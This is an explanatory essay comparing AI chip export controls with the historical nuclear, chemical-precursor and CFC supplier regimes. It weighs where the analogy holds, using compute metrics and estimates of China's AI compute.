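# Where AI chips break the analogy with nuclear materials, CFCs and chemical precursors

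## What were the three supplier clubs, and who supplies AI chips?

A supplier club is a small group of producing states that agree on common terms for selling a technology or material, usually to keep it from certain uses or buyers. Nuclear exporters formed one in 1975, and exporters of chemical weapons ingredients formed another in 1985. In 1987 about two dozen governments, including the leading producers, signed a treaty to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer. AI chips, the processors built for training or running AI models in data centres, also come from very few places, and many writers on AI policy propose governing them similarly.

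The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, are informal arrangements without legal force. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs, by contrast, is a binding treaty that every state has joined.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Nuclear export controls grew out of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits all other parties not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III.2 forbids parties from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and bookkeeping that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

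The article does not specify which equipment counts. Fifteen states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to decide this (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The Zangger Committee's list was short, and its authority came from the NPT, which France, a major exporter, had refused to join.

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device it had built with the help of Canadian and American technology. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor without safeguards, partly because the two governments made the deal before the IAEA existed, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on newly opened British archives. The United States responded to the test by inviting six other suppliers to talks in London: Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom, West Germany and, despite the Cold War,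 the Soviet Union. By early 1978 the group had fifteen members and had published its guidelines through the IAEA.

Those guidelines began with a "trigger list" of nuclear material, reactors, and the plants and equipment for enriching uranium, making fuel or reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel). These items have hardly any use outside the nuclear field, and selling one triggers a demand for safeguards. Before it licenses a sale, the exporting government must obtain formal assurances from the buyer's government that the goods will not be used for a nuclear explosive, that the buyer will protect them physically, and that any resale will carry the same conditions. Since 1992, a non-nuclear-weapon state must also have accepted "full-scope safeguards", which cover all its nuclear activities and not just the plant it imports.

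In the same year the members added a list of dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools and very strong steels, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also help to make a bomb. They limited the list to items they considered "significant" and "controllable", according to the group's account of itself, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (IAEA, 2026). Speaking for the group's chair, Tropepi pointed out in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026) that the NPT article covers neither dual-use goods nor technology such as reactor designs. The guidelines cover both. Since 2004 they have also contained an end-use control, often called a catch-all, which requires a licence for goods on neither list when the goods are or may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme.

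A member that refuses a licence for a dual-use item notifies the others, which have promised to consult it before approving such a transfer. The rejected buyer can still try a supplier in another member country, whose government may approve the sale after that consultation.

National authorities alone enforce the guidelines. Members write them into their own export laws and decide on each licence themselves. According to the IAEA document, the group takes no collective decisions on licences and has no mechanism for limiting supply, no formal secretariat and no general budget. Almost all licence refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

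The group now has 48 member governments, including Russia and China, and decides by consensus, so one objection can block a new list entry or a new member. India and Pakistan have both applied to join, but the members have turned them down each time because neither belongs to the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. India still got much of what it wanted through an exception to the group's central rule, even though an Indian nuclear explosion had prompted the group's creation. In 2008 the members agreed to allow nuclear exports to India's safeguarded civilian plants, after India had separated these from its military ones and promised, among other things, to continue its moratorium on testing.

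The group's clearest early success concerned Pakistan, though it deserves only part of the credit. France had contracted to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which would have opened a route to plutonium. In March 1977, France told Pakistan it would cancel the sale. The suppliers had by then agreed to exercise restraint in such exports, but Stewart shows that the Carter administration pressed France mainly outside the group.

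Pakistan took the enrichment route instead, and the club failed to stop it. Pakistan's buyers sought parts that also had civilian uses, and no list then covered these parts. British officials knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, which set the frequency of the current driving an electric motor. Inverters are used in lifts, and a high-frequency type also drives the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

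The suppliers' group was the obvious place to agree on a common control, but it held no full meeting for more than thirteen years after September 1977. France would not accept full-scope safeguards, and the United States had moved its efforts to an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union had all wanted to keep meeting. In 1978 Britain decided to control inverters on its own and asked other manufacturing countries individually to do the same. Pakistan had working centrifuges that year. Stewart thinks a functioning group would probably have coordinated such controls, and that those that did emerge in the 1980s were slow and uneven. The members met again in March 1991, chiefly because of the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which had exploited the same gap in controls.

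AQ Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, later used his purchasing network to sell centrifuge equipment. In October 2003 American and Italian authorities had five containers taken off a German-flagged ship, the BBC China, in the Italian port of Taranto. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia, bound for Libya via Dubai. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) reports that Libya had ordered a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which would have needed about a million parts, and that Iran and North Korea were earlier customers. The nuclear analyst David Albright regards these cases as "a massive failure in the multilateral export control regime", according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*.

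How much harm the network did is disputed. Libya left much of the equipment in its crates, and Iran and North Korea did a lot of their own buying. *Nuclear Black Markets*, a study discussed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, links the rise of private dealers to tighter controls on sales between states. On that reading, the controls made it hard to buy from governments, so determined buyers turned to private dealers.

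### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits what its own members make and use, and its membership is universal. It is therefore not strictly a supplier club, which restricts what outsiders can buy. It belongs in the comparison because it began among a few producers and large consumers. It needed only eleven ratifications to enter into force, provided that those parties accounted for at least two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the controlled substances.

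The Protocol does not count plain tonnes. It multiplies the quantity of each gas by an ozone-depleting potential, which expresses the damage a tonne does relative to a tonne of CFC-11, a common gas for blowing foam. CFC-11 itself scores 1, and halon-1301, a gas for putting out fires, scores 10. The sum for a group of gases is a country's "calculated level" of production. Consumption follows by simple arithmetic:

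consumption = production + imports − exports

The treaty caps both production and consumption of CFCs. If it had capped only production, a country could have closed its factories and imported the gas. The 1987 version, reproduced in the European Union's legal database, EUR-Lex, required each party eventually to cut both to 50% of their 1986 levels. Producers could exceed the production cap by up to 15% of the 1986 level, to meet the basic needs of developing countries and to let parties concentrate production in fewer plants. Later decisions replaced the 50% cut with a phase-out, which took effect in 1996 for developed countries and in 2010 for developing ones, with narrow exemptions.

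The parties restricted trade with states that stayed outside the treaty. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* obliges every party to ban imports of the original controlled substances from non-parties from 1 January 1990. A ban on exports to non-parties followed in 1993. A country that refused to join therefore lost its customers and suppliers in member countries, and it lost more of them as each new member joined.

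Developing countries with low consumption per head received ten extra years to comply. They also received money from a Multilateral Fund, which developed countries pay into and which covers the agreed additional cost of switching to other chemicals. An Executive Committee manages the fund. Three UN agencies, the World Bank and the aid agencies of individual countries carry out the fund's projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*.

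Most treaties change only when each member ratifies the change, but the parties to the Protocol can tighten, or "adjust", the limits on a substance it already covers without ratification. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, they can vote "as a last resort", according to the treaty text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI. An adjustment then needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice. For example, the parties agreed on faster cuts in Copenhagen in November 1992, and these bound all of them from the following September, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

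The Protocol relies mainly on reporting for enforcement. Each party reports its annual production, imports and exports, and a committee handles cases of parties that miss their targets. The committee usually starts with advice and financial help. The parties can go further and suspend a state's treaty rights, including its right to trade in the controlled gases as a member.

The result is very good by the measure that matters most, the state of the ozone layer. The WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the stratosphere over Antarctica have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the levels before the ozone hole. With current policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2066 over the Antarctic. The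 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), but NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributed the extra loss to weather and considered the long-term recovery still on track. A more lasting worry is the exemption for feedstock, controlled chemicals that factories turn entirely into other products. Emissions from feedstock, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to ten years, according to the research behind Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

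The worst known breach came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues showed that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, even though reported production had fallen to almost zero by 2010. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mostly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Scientists detected the increase, which didn't appear in the official figures, because the gas escapes into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it.

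### The Australia Group

A precursor is a chemical that can be used to make a chemical weapon but usually also has lawful industrial uses, such as in pesticides, plastics or medicines. During the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–88, the United Nations investigated reports of chemical attacks. According to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025), the inquiry found that several Western states had been the source of precursors, equipment and materials. Fifteen states and the European Commission set up the Australia Group in 1985 to align their export controls. Australia has chaired the group ever since, and the Australian foreign ministry houses its small secretariat.

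The group keeps five common control lists, which cover chemical precursors; chemical manufacturing equipment and its software and technology; biological equipment; human and animal pathogens and toxins; and plant pathogens. Listed items may be exported only with a licence. In deciding whether to grant one, the national authority weighs the buyer, the stated use and the risk of diversion, which means a lawfully sold item reaching a forbidden buyer or being put to a forbidden use. An end-use control covers items outside the lists.

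Australia Group members tell each other which exports they have refused. Under a "no undercut" policy, they promise to consult a member before making a sale that it has denied on proliferation grounds. As in the nuclear group, the promises are political, each government makes its own licensing decisions, and changes need consensus. Between meetings, though, the Australia Group can pass some proposals if no member objects before a deadline.

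In June 2026 the Australia Group consisted of 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group, 2026). It has almost stopped growing, with Mexico joining in 2013 and India in 2018. Russia and China are not members. States can declare that they will follow its rules without joining, as Kazakhstan did in 2015 and Albania and Montenegro did in 2025.

Brockmann finds that the Australia Group agrees on changes to its lists more reliably than any other export control group, and links its relative health to its members' like-mindedness. Russia's war against Ukraine has hampered the groups to which Russia belongs. Even so, the Australia Group has made no major reform in ten years.

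Applicants to the Australia Group must make, export or tranship controlled items, and must belong to the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. One of these, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, has its own inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Australia Group is older than the Convention, and relations between the two were uneasy at first. Non-aligned states argued that the Convention's article on economic development ruled out barriers to the chemical trade. The group's members replied that their controls helped to carry out the Convention's purpose. China has since made a broader version of this complaint. The UN General Assembly adopted China's resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and many governments read them as criticism of all such groups.

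In an early failure of the controls, a network of Western suppliers was found in the late 1980s to have enabled Libya to build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Governments then tightened their controls. Syria was a harder case, because the licensing system worked as designed. In 2013 the German government disclosed that it had licensed the export of well over 100 tonnes of dual-use chemicals to Syria between 2002 and 2006, after accepting the buyers' stated civilian purposes. It maintained that the chemicals had gone to civilian use, but German authorities could hardly have verified this in a country that had a secret weapons programme and had not yet joined the Convention. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its stocks, though not all of them. In June 2026 the Australia Group noted that the OPCW's Director-General had reported, on 24 May, a significant find of undeclared munitions, chemicals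 and equipment from the former regime's programme.

The group's main success is that many non-members use its lists. In 2004 the UN Security Council required all states to maintain export controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Brockmann reports that most states that have since introduced a control system use some version of the Australia Group's lists, often because they copied the European Union's list, which incorporates them. A precursor that needs a licence in Germany is therefore likely to need one in many countries that never joined. It is harder to tell how many weapons programmes the rules stopped, because a sale that a supplier quietly declined seldom leaves a public record.

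### What an AI chip is and how governments measure it

Training and running an AI model both consist largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, an enormous number of times. An ordinary processor does relatively few of these operations at once, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time, supplied with data by stacks of very fast memory next to them. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and has become the standard of comparison, can perform nearly a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Developers of large models connect tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in a data centre. The computing power available for this work is called compute.

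The bit length is the number of binary digits with which a chip stores each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to handle, and the H100 processes 8-bit numbers at twice the speed of 16-bit ones. A speed figure therefore means little until one knows the bit length behind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, deals with this by multiplying the two. Its score, total processing performance (TPP), is

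TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The H100's peak is about 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the speed doubles, the bit length halves, and the score comes out the same. Where the results differ, the highest one counts. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed that a chip reaches by skipping zeros, and BIS disregards it. In its rules of October 2023 BIS set the main licensing threshold at 4,800, just below the score of the A100, Nvidia's previous leading chip.

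An H100-equivalent is a unit for counting any mix of AI chips as a number of H100s. Analysts usually divide a chip's peak speed by the H100's at the same bit length, then multiply by the number of chips. The figures below follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Peak speed at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
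| H100 (2022) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1 |
| H20, designed for sale in China | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| B200 (2024) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 2.3 |

A data centre with 10,000 A100s and 1,000 B200s thus holds about 5,500 H100-equivalents.

Both measures describe arithmetic at full speed, which chips rarely sustain, and leave out memory. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but moves data in and out of memory somewhat faster. When a model is writing an answer, the chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating, so for that work an H20 is worth considerably more than 0.15 of an H100.

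### Who makes AI chips

Making an advanced chip starts with lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. It ships a few dozen a year, each priced well above $100 million. ASML depends on other suppliers, notably the German firm Zeiss for mirrors. A chip factory also needs machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers of material, and most of the leading suppliers are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) or Japanese (Tokyo Electron).

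Most companies that design AI chips own no factories. They send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which in 2025 earned about 70% of the world's revenue from making chips that other companies design. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips produced outside China, including those of Nvidia, AMD and Google. It has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its capacity remains in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives for making chips this advanced, but both make far fewer.

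The fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, comes almost entirely from three companies. SK Hynix of South Korea sold more than half of it in 2025. Samsung, also South Korean, and the American firm Micron sold nearly all the rest. TSMC then mounts the memory beside the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Memory and packaging have at times limited the supply of AI chips more than processor production has.

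Nvidia, an American company, dominates the last stage, though its share depends on which chips are counted. By common estimates, it earned 80 to 90% of the revenue from AI chips sold to outside customers in 2025, with AMD a distant second. Google and Amazon also design chips, which they install mostly in their own data centres and rent out. The research institute Epoch AI included these chips when it estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia accounted for roughly 60% of the world's AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents.

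The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan therefore hold most of what a supplier of AI chips needs. These five places are fewer than the seven governments that met in London in 1975. The five have no common control list for AI chips and don't exchange denial notices, though several have joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains. The nearest thing to a shared rule is American law, which requires a licence for many chips made abroad with American software or equipment. Practically every advanced factory uses such software or equipment.

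China is the only other country with a substantial supply chain of its own. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC, the largest Chinese chip manufacturer, makes them. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, so SMIC has printed fine patterns with an older type of machine and several passes per layer, which costs more and ruins more chips. Even so, Huawei's Ascend 910C, which began shipping in quantity in 2025, has a TPP of about 12,000, three-quarters that of an H100. The larger problem has been producing enough processors and memory. Memory is limited because American controls also cover the three big memory makers, and Chinese firms have only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory themselves.

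## Why are AI chips compared with these materials, and when does a difference matter?

The comparison with nuclear materials has become part of the public argument over chip sales. In January 2026 the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor, the H100's successor, to China. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called this "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). In April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a milder comparison, with enriched uranium, to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who rejected it, saying "it's a chip that they can make themselves". Amodei and Huang were both arguing in their companies' interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them. Researchers without that interest disagree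 in much the same way.

### The case for treating chips like uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for the comparison. In it, nineteen researchers at OpenAI, universities and research institutes argue that compute is the easiest input to AI for governments to control. The other technical inputs, data and algorithms, are information, which people can copy at almost no cost.

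They list four properties of compute. It is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and rate each one by its specifications, as BIS does with TPP. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

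Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and data and algorithms high on none. They admit that detection has limits, because a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are calculating, and an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site.

An appendix to the paper compares chips with uranium. Mining companies turn uranium ore into a powder called yellowcake. Enrichment plants then raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, a little for power stations and much further for bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models, whose abilities may or may not reach a worrying level. Both processes are long and expensive, and outsiders can monitor them. Officials can also measure quantities involved in each, such as the degree of enrichment or a chip's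 operations per watt.

Governments have monitored the uranium route for decades, largely through what Sastry and colleagues describe as accounting. They keep and check records of who makes nuclear material, where it goes, and how its owners use and dispose of it. They watch enrichment capacity especially closely because it largely determines "breakout time", the minimum time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Sastry and colleagues partly credit this system for the small number of nuclear-armed states and the absence of nuclear terrorism. They suggest that governments could track chips in a similar way, from the factory to the data centre.

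They even see an advantage for chips. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, a range they take from a 2019 book on safeguards edited by James Doyle. Some steps in making chips, by contrast, depend on a single company. But this compares finished goods with the steps of chip production that have the fewest companies. At least fourteen companies design AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and ten Chinese firms whose output the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* That is well within the nuclear range. The suppliers' advantage is further up the supply chain, in lithography machines, memory and TSMC's factories.

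A footnote to the appendix corrects the basic analogy. A chip is the machine that carries out the process, and data is the material that goes through it. An AI chip therefore corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

The correction makes the comparison less encouraging for a supplier club. A power station uses up its fuel, so its suppliers can stop deliveries if the owner breaks the terms. Centrifuges and chips keep working after the sale even if the buyer breaks the terms. Nuclear suppliers also controlled centrifuges worse than any other item, as Pakistan's programme showed.

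Chips lose their value quickly, and the draft treaty puts their useful life at only a few years. For this reason, its members would normally approve chip sales to one another, but there would be no presumption of approval for sales of chipmaking machines.

Sastry and colleagues concede other limits to the comparison. Enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a capable AI model. Chips emit no radiation, so customs officers cannot find them with radiation detectors, and inspectors could not use the measurements that nuclear safeguards rely on. The nuclear rules themselves developed piecemeal in response to crises, and states still disagree over them. The most serious limit is that anyone who downloads a published model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can skip the training and most of the chips, whereas a person who learns how a bomb works still needs the uranium.

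### The objection that outsiders can find substitutes

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no input comparable to enriched uranium or plutonium. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They grant that compute comes closest, but say it falls short because smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite the controls, Chinese companies have strong incentives to learn what TSMC and ASML know, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

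Huang made similar points more confidently when speaking to Patel. He argued that Chinese firms can combine larger numbers of older chips and have plenty of electricity to run them, and that a shortage of compute has driven their researchers to devise very good algorithms. Patel replied that the founders of Chinese AI companies themselves complain of a lack of compute.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "excludable". Sastry and colleagues mean that a chip's holder can control who uses that chip. Horowitz and Kahn mean that suppliers can control who gets access to the resource. The first can be true without the second, since a data centre's owner can shut out every other user even if Huawei sells similar chips to anyone who asks. Horowitz and Kahn's meaning matters here because a supplier club needs power over the market.

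Taken strictly, though, their condition would also disqualify the nuclear suppliers' club, since Pakistan and North Korea both built nuclear weapons despite the controls. The controls still had some value, because others could get the controlled items only slowly, at great expense and at the risk of being found out.

Horowitz and Kahn themselves accept that controls can give a country a window of time before competitors catch up. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), Wessner concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may influence when a country gets a capability more than whether it does. The remaining dispute, over how long the delay lasts and what is given up to achieve it, is narrower and easier to resolve.

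Horowitz and Kahn also argue that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Acquiring a first AI chip does not transform a state's position the way even a crude bomb does. They present this as a reason to reject the nuclear framework, but it also makes a chip club's task easier in one way. The nuclear system has failed badly if enough uranium for a single bomb goes astray, whereas a thousand smuggled H100s would make up about 1% of a large data centre. A chip club can therefore tolerate far more leakage and still have an effect. Patel similarly told Huang that any extra compute helps its owner train a better model. The drawback is that there is no obvious point at which a chip club has failed.

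Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, agree that a nuclear bomb and a large AI model both depend on finite physical inputs that few can supply, but they think the important similarities end there. A country can run nuclear power stations without the steps that are unique to bomb-making, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep the two apart. Nothing comparable separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, because the same model may help one user find a drug and another make a nerve agent. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have built a theory of arms control around this kind of distinction.

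### Eight lessons and the conditions they need

A list of differences does not show whether the comparison is useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. Each work deals with the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety rules. Hatz found that much of this work doesn't depend on the two technologies being closely alike. Some researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others look for mistakes to avoid, or cite proposals from the 1940s to show that governments have considered radical measures before.

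Her main argument is that the differences in an analogy can be instructive. If a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is useful to know why. Failed policies can be instructive too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed likely to preserve the American lead. The NPT became possible later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. A rival may well suspect that a chip club run by the leading AI power would also preserve that power's lead.

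This defence of the analogy does not extend to every proposal. Hatz grants that transferring a policy directly from one field to another requires close similarity, so proposals that do this need a stricter test. These include a supplier club for chips and the parts of the well-known *Superintelligence Strategy* and *Chips for Peace* that would restrict access to chips.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer finds that a governance structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI on three conditions: AI could do serious and widespread harm, only actors with a lot of money and equipment can obtain and run it, and it depends on physical goods that governments can watch and restrict. On this approach, AI needs to share only the features of nuclear technology that made nuclear governance possible.

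The same reasoning applies to the separate parts of a supplier club. Each lesson consists of a mechanism and the conditions it needs to work. A difference between chips and the earlier goods stops a lesson from applying to chips only if it removes one of those conditions. The history of the three clubs offers eight lessons.

| Lesson | Conditions | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| A few suppliers can set terms | Buyers cannot soon get an adequate substitute elsewhere, and the suppliers hold together | The nuclear exporters' guidelines of the 1970s |
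| Common lists stop undercutting | Members can define the item precisely and tell each other what they have refused | The Australia Group's "no undercut" policy |
| End-use controls catch unlisted items | The exporter can find out who will use the item and for what | The nuclear group's catch-all |
| Members must be able to revise the rules without renegotiating them | Members accept a procedure in advance, and it keeps pace with the technology | The Montreal Protocol's adjustments |
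| Joining must pay and staying out must cost | Members control something that outsiders want and can safely share it with those who join | The Protocol's trade bans and Multilateral Fund |
| The club must bring in new suppliers | The newcomer gains more from common rules than from selling freely | The Soviet Union's seat at the London talks in 1975 |
| Inspectors must count and check the material | They can identify each item, and its owner lets them in | IAEA safeguards |
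| A wider treaty norm gives the club legitimacy | Most states accept the norm and see the club as serving it | The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention |

Some differences that look important do not affect the conditions. For example, nuclear inspectors rely heavily on radiation, and chips are not radioactive. But chips can be inspected as long as someone can identify and reach them. They can carry serial numbers, which an inspector inside a data centre could read. The lack of radiation makes smuggled chips harder to catch at a border, but inspectors could still count the chips in declared data centres.

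In other cases the condition was already weak in the earlier clubs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the assumptions behind American chip controls. Officials must be able to check the buyer and the use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and prevent forbidden buyers from getting equivalent compute through the cloud or from many weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities. German officials could hardly check what became of the chemicals they had licensed for Syria, so checking end use after a sale is an old problem. It is harder to find a parallel in the chemical trade for a forbidden buyer who uses a chip without importing it.

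The lesson about few suppliers depends on whether the suppliers keep cooperating and how fast substitutes appear. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), calls the American controls of October 2022 the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime for advanced chips, and names the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group among its analogues. He points out that the controls rely on the cooperation of the other main suppliers. Ansari thinks the suppliers' dominance may last only about as long as it would take to develop and spread chips that can report or restrict their own use. He cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread adoption.

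Applying the test takes judgment, because conditions are usually present to some degree and three clubs make a small sample. Among the works that Hatz reviewed, Zaidi and Dafoe warn that nuclear history is a single case, and Ord notes that nobody can observe how events would have gone otherwise. The conditions with the best support are those whose absence led to a visible failure. For example, Pakistan bought inverters before any common list covered them, which is good evidence that lists and regular revision matter. The evidence that a treaty norm makes a club more effective is weaker, because the nuclear group developed alongside the NPT and nobody can say how well it would have worked without it.

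### Adding up an excluded state's compute

Sceptics of the comparison raise six main differences: the large civilian market for chips, their general-purpose use, fast product cycles, the stock already sold, remote access through the cloud, and algorithms that reduce the need for chips. Most of these matter because they can leave an excluded state (one to which a club refuses or limits supply) with more computing power than the club intended. The following identity is a simple way to keep track of them for this comparison, not an established model.

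effective compute = (lawful holdings + smuggled + home-made + rented) × algorithmic efficiency

The terms in brackets are amounts of compute, measured in H100-equivalents. "Lawful holdings" are imported chips that the state's companies bought legally, and "rented" means chips abroad that they use over a network. Algorithmic efficiency is the AI performance that developers get from a given amount of compute, set to 1 at the chosen starting date. If developers later need only half the compute for the same performance, it rises to 2.

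ChinaTalk has in effect estimated the missing figures for China, using sales data up to about the end of 2025 and simulations for the two channels that leave few public records.

| Term | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Difference that acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful holdings | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | General-purpose use; fast product cycles |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | Stock already sold |
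| Home-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Civilian market |
| Rented | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Remote access |

China's total is about 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), roughly 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates for the leading chip designers worldwide. The smuggling figure is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026) is 660,000, which would raise the total to about 3 million.

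These totals combine chips that are not directly comparable. H20s make up nearly half of China's lawful holdings, and the unit understates their value for running models. Chinese chips may not reach their advertised speed in practice. A government can also order a cloud company to cut off a customer, but it cannot cut off access to chips already in Shanghai.

Each difference mainly affects one term. A large civilian market affects home-made chips, because when a club refuses to supply a country with enormous demand, buyers there turn to local chipmakers. General-purpose use affects lawful holdings, because chips licensed for running a shopping site could also train a model for cyberattacks.

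Fast product cycles also add to lawful holdings, because companies can design around a rule before officials update it. The October 2022 controls restricted chips based on both arithmetic speed and networking speed, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China with slower networking. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 155,000 H100-equivalents of these two chips in the year before BIS restricted them too. Those purchases make up a third of China's lawful holdings.

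Chips already sold can add to the smuggled term, because a chip held lawfully in a third country can later be passed to a forbidden buyer. Remote access adds to the rented term. Better algorithms increase the multiplier outside the brackets, which raises the value of every chip the state can use, including those it obtained before the club existed.

Better algorithms multiply what developers can do with all their chips, so they can quickly offset the loss of chips from one source. If China had never obtained any smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's total would be 16% lower, and developers could make up for that with algorithms about 19% more efficient. Without any rented chips, the total would be 36% lower, and the algorithms would need to be about 56% more efficient.

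But better algorithms help the supplier states too. A method that spreads to everyone multiplies effective compute on both sides and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Sastry and colleagues therefore distinguish relative from absolute capability. As long as extra compute keeps improving models, the developers with the most compute are likely to build the most capable ones, so the supplier states may preserve a lead. They will find it much harder to stop others from reaching a fixed level of capability, such as that of a leading model from 2023.

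The terms inside the brackets also change at different speeds. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. If the United States enforced strict controls on remote access and smuggling and withdrew its licences for H200 sales, the American advantage in 2027 would rise from 6:1 to 12:1.

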